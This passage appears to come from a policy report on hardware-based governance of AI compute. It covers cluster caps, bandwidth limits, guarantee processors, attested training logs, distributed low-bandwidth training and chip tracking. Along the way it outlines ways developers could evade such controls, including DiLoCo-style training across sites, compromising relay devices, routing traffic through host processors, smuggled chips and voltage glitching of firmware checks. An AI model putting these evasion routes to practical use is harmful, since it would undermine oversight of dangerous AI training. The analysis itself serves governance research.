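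The two speeds are set far apart because training and inference need very different amounts of bandwidth between pods. Pods that train a model together must exchange gradients, or corrections to its weights, which are about as large as the model itself, while pods that answer users only need to pass on requests and answers. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, sending one full set of gradients takes 40 seconds at 400 Gb/s and 185 days at 1 Mb/s. The 1 Mb/s link can still carry about 20,000 words of text a second.

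Such a slow link would also hinder legitimate work. Loading a one-terabyte model over it would take 93 days, so the operator would need another route for models, which inspectors would also have to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that networking limits could affect workloads other than frontier training.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many partners an accelerator can exchange data with, which only an authority such as a regulator can raise. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and checks its partners' identities before exchanging data. The accelerators could encrypt everything they send, and the authority would control who receives the decryption keys. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs already encrypt the traffic between them, so some of the hardware exists, but no outside authority controls those keys.

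The device allow-lists in earlier sections cannot replace such a cap, because a developer who needs no secret from a key broker can boot an image without the list. The accelerators, or equipment the developer cannot bypass, have to enforce the cap.

An operating licence is one way to give an outside party something to withhold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) describes a security module that requires a chip to have a licence key to operate, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A regulator could attach a cluster limit to the licence.

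### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let an authority change the rules for AI chips after they leave the factory. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. Petrie and colleagues would place a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure.

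Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a version they call an interlock, which sits on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator. It could replace an existing network card, much as Amazon uses its own Nitro cards to enforce the separation between VMs. A group of accelerators would then form as follows:

1. The developer declares which accelerators will send data to which others, with an identifier for each.
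2. Each guarantee processor reads this map to find its accelerator's partners.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission to send data to them. The authority returns a signed approval and the partners' public keys, and it may set a limit on time or bandwidth.
4. The guarantee processor creates a session key, encrypts it for each approved partner and sends it.
5. The partners decrypt the key, check the approval if the rules require it, and load the key into their encryption hardware.

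An accelerator outside the approved group receives only ciphertext. If the authority never approves a map with more than 256 accelerators, the exchange enforces the cap in the example. The protocol matches this report's subject most closely because an outside party approves each endpoint before any data moves. Petrie and Aarne describe a second version in which each guarantee processor looks up the keys in a local table, which removes the authority's control over individual groups.

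Each accelerator uses one session key for all its partners to save work, so an attacker who breaks into a single guarantee processor could read or forge traffic from every accelerator that sends data to it. A replacement network card handles traffic between servers but not the data GPUs exchange directly over NVLink. It could limit the number of servers or racks in a group, but another mechanism would have to establish how many GPUs each contains.

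### Certifying a run

Under an international agreement, states might want proof of what a cluster did even if no rule limited its size. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must both confirm that declared work was as claimed and check that nobody did undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

Accelerators could keep attested logs of their activity during declared work. Petrie and Aarne describe a method that takes snapshots of memory at random times during training and stores a hash of each in protected hardware. Afterwards, the developer gives an auditor the full snapshots and the code and data that produced the changes between them. The auditor checks the snapshots against the hashes and can rerun parts of the work. Attestation from a confidential VM could also show which software and GPUs the developer used.

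Inspectors can look for undeclared work in a known data centre by comparing the declared total with what the hardware could have done. In the example, 256 accelerators could perform 6.6 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. If the developer declares 4 × 10^23, the inspectors still have to account for 2.6 × 10^23. Power meters might confirm that the accelerators were idle for part of the month. Baker and colleagues would also use network taps that both sides have vetted, because a developer could otherwise leave some accelerators out of its report.

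Confidential computing can strengthen such a report, but Petrie and Aarne point out that it cannot force a developer to use software that produces one. Baker and colleagues therefore add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence to the technical checks. These measures depend on people talking, but they need little new technology.

### Feasibility ratings

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings that matter here are:

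| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Limits on cluster size in outside infrastructure | Near-term |
| Workload reports from confidential computing | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits built into chips | Speculative |
| Approval of each run by several parties | Speculative |

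Other studies broadly agree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term but calls their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable", because training methods need less and less communication. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to circumvent both on-chip features and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible but say early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

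In the April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari gives workload reports a low rating, partly because of an outdated claim that confidential GPUs do not yet support workloads on several GPUs. Ansari cites Petrie and colleagues, who wrote a year earlier. Eight GPUs can now share one confidential VM (see the section on GPUs), so the remaining limit is the size of the VM. A run on 64,300 accelerators would need more than 8,000 such VMs, each checking its peers, and no published test comes close to that scale.

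### Training across slow links

A developer could try to evade a cluster cap by linking several permitted groups. Ordinary training combines gradients at every step, which is impractical over a slow link. DiLoCo, a family of methods that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each group its own copy of the model. The groups train separately for many steps, average their changes and continue from the result. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spreads the communication over time so that training can continue during it, and Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) tolerates failed hardware and different types of chips.

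The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the useful part as

useful operations = operations performed × η

η = η(interval) × η(compression) × η(copies).

The three factors represent the losses from infrequent exchanges, gradient compression and averaging many copies. Averaging usually causes the largest loss. In Rahman's simulations, η(copies) ranges from 0.15 to 0.90, while infrequent exchanges cause losses of 2–10% and compression about 1%.

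Rahman then estimated the hardware cost of training runs lasting at most two years across sites of no more than 16 H100s each, joined by 100 Mbps internet connections. A run of 10^24 operations would cost $1.6 million. A run of 10^25 would cost $31 million, about three times as much as on a single cluster, and a run of 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion.

The largest of these runs would produce a weaker model than a well-designed central run with the same total compute. A small site cannot hold a large model, so the developer would train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would only match a well-designed central run of 2.1 × 10^25. Groups of 256 would be less affected because they have more memory. In the earlier example, reaching 5 × 10^26 in two years would take 31 groups if they lost no work to the slow links, or 77 if they lost 60% of it.

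The practical evidence comes from much smaller runs. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which a single group of 256 could perform in 22 days. It was computing for 94.5% of the time and compressed its gradients 146-fold with little loss of quality, so the method works at that size. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would be about a thousand times larger. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. He is confident that distributed runs can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the figures for runs above 10^26 operations.

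How well a cap works depends on how slow the outside link is. Rahman gives these hardware costs for 10^25 operations with small sites:

| Connection | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | $13 million |
| 100 Mbps | $31 million |
| 30 Mbps | $119 million |
| 10 Mbps | $2.8 billion |

Ansari mentions a US government request for comment that proposed a limit of 1 GB/s outside the pod. That equals 8 Gbps, eight times the fastest connection in the table, so it would do little to stop low-communication training. The 1 Mb/s limit is one-tenth the speed of the slowest connection. At that speed, sending the gradients for the trillion-weight model would take about 30 hours, even with 150-fold compression. Rahman did not model such a slow link, but costs rise so steeply below 30 Mbps that the limit would probably be a serious obstacle to pretraining.

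Rahman considers bandwidth caps ineffective because a developer with hidden sites can buy ordinary internet connections. That objection is weaker when the accelerators or sealed network equipment enforce the cap. O'Gara and colleagues describe two other ways around a cap. The developer could compromise a few devices and use them to carry averaged gradients between pods, which would be much cheaper than compromising every accelerator. The developer could also send data through the server's main processor instead of the direct links between chips. A cap therefore has to cover every network card attached to the server as well as the accelerators.

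Rahman says that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, are easier to split among sites than pretraining. Much of the work in a reinforcement-learning run is generating text, and a link too slow for gradients would still carry that text between pods. A cap designed to permit inference would therefore also permit this part of training.

### Accelerators outside the scheme

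A developer could avoid the cap by using accelerators that do not enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency. It finds that the proposals concentrate on controlling known facilities and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. According to its analysis, enforcement would fail first with hidden chips as the number needed for a violation falls.

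Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but 256 H100s would draw only about a quarter of a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building.

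New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Even so, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs. At $25,000 each, the price Rahman uses for an H100, that would be 6,400 GPUs, enough for 25 groups.

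Rahman prefers a chip registry as the remedy, backed by whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work. Distributed training wastes some computing power, so an evader needs more chips than a central cluster would, and a registry covering most chips makes them harder to collect. Rahman also recommends that owners register any cluster above a memory limit, even if its computing speed is below the threshold, because memory determines how large a model each site can train.

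Chips could help by proving roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. If thousands of chips stopped replying, that would be a warning. This only works for chips that have the feature, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis.

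### Who would hold the keys

Whoever can approve a group, sign new firmware or renew a licence decides who may train. Today NVIDIA, as the manufacturer, is closest to having this power, because it signs its GPUs' firmware and controls the root of their certificates. A national regulator could take over this role in its own territory, but a rival state would probably not accept chips that a foreign government can switch off.

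Petrie and colleagues say the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. In their design, each guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update every three months and disable its chip if it misses one. The states could require joint approval for each update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list of the keys that identify approved devices, so that outsiders can compare the lists.

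Joint control needs a rule for disagreement. Suppose five states must all sign each renewal. If licences lapse without a signature, any one state can shut down everyone's chips by doing nothing. If licences continue by default, one state can block a new restriction in the same way. A majority vote avoids both problems, but three states could then vote to cut the other two off from chips they paid for. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of joint control over training runs, and that how to treat an unresponsive signatory is still an open question.

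The authority would also have to protect its own keys, since a thief could use them to approve any group.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is a concern because a request to form a group reveals who is about to train, when, and on how many accelerators. Audits can reveal much more, including code and data. A fixed set avoids most of this because its built-in limit means nobody has to ask permission. With flexHEGs, the devices could combine their records and sign a statement that a run stayed below a threshold without revealing the exact figure. Baker and colleagues would also limit oversight to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes most companies and researchers.

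Misuse by governments is harder to address. An authority that can refuse a licence for safety reasons can also refuse one to a political opponent or a trade rival. Ansari considers this the main objection to disabling chips remotely. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues would make the design open source and keep the tamper response separate, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures make secret abuse harder, but they do not help a country that the approving states have agreed to exclude.

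Gomes raises the problem from the perspective of poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, so most countries already depend on others for computing power. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. The paper favours hardware controls under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Fixed sets might suit such an arrangement, because exporters could sell small pods to countries they would otherwise refuse to supply.

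These goals conflict. A fixed set with no remote switch gives governments little to abuse, but nobody can tighten it as algorithms improve. A flexHEG can adapt, but that ability also makes it dangerous if the wrong people control it.

The cost of the hardware itself may be tolerable. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. Asad and Grunseid's training tests on B200s suggest that actual losses can be higher.

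Hardware failures also make a fixed pod hard to maintain. Rahman cites a Meta training run that had one hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a pod of 256 GPUs would have a failure about every eight days. Some failures would require a replacement part, so a pod that accepts no new chips would gradually shrink. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem. Manufacturers could include spare accelerators in each pod, but the rule would then have to prevent the owner from using them to exceed the cap.

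The other practical difficulty is retrofitting existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a firmware update that would disable a chip without a current licence. It estimates that some existing chips could support this within a year, though chips without the necessary security features could not. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner may be able to defeat firmware checks by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Replacing network cards is another way to retrofit existing servers, but large cloud companies would have to give up equipment they designed for their own networks.

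Guarantee processors built into new accelerators would be more secure but slower to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that they would displace older accelerators in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in October 2026, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034.

### The law in 2026

None of the laws that Ansari and Rahman reviewed in spring 2026 requires a cluster cap, a guarantee processor or attested workload reports. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK all rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

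The closest precedent is US Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in January 2025. It required reports on computing clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 Gbit/s of networking bandwidth, but did not limit what the accelerators could connect to. Reaching the operations threshold would take roughly 100,000 accelerators at the speed in the example.

The international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 were still proposals.
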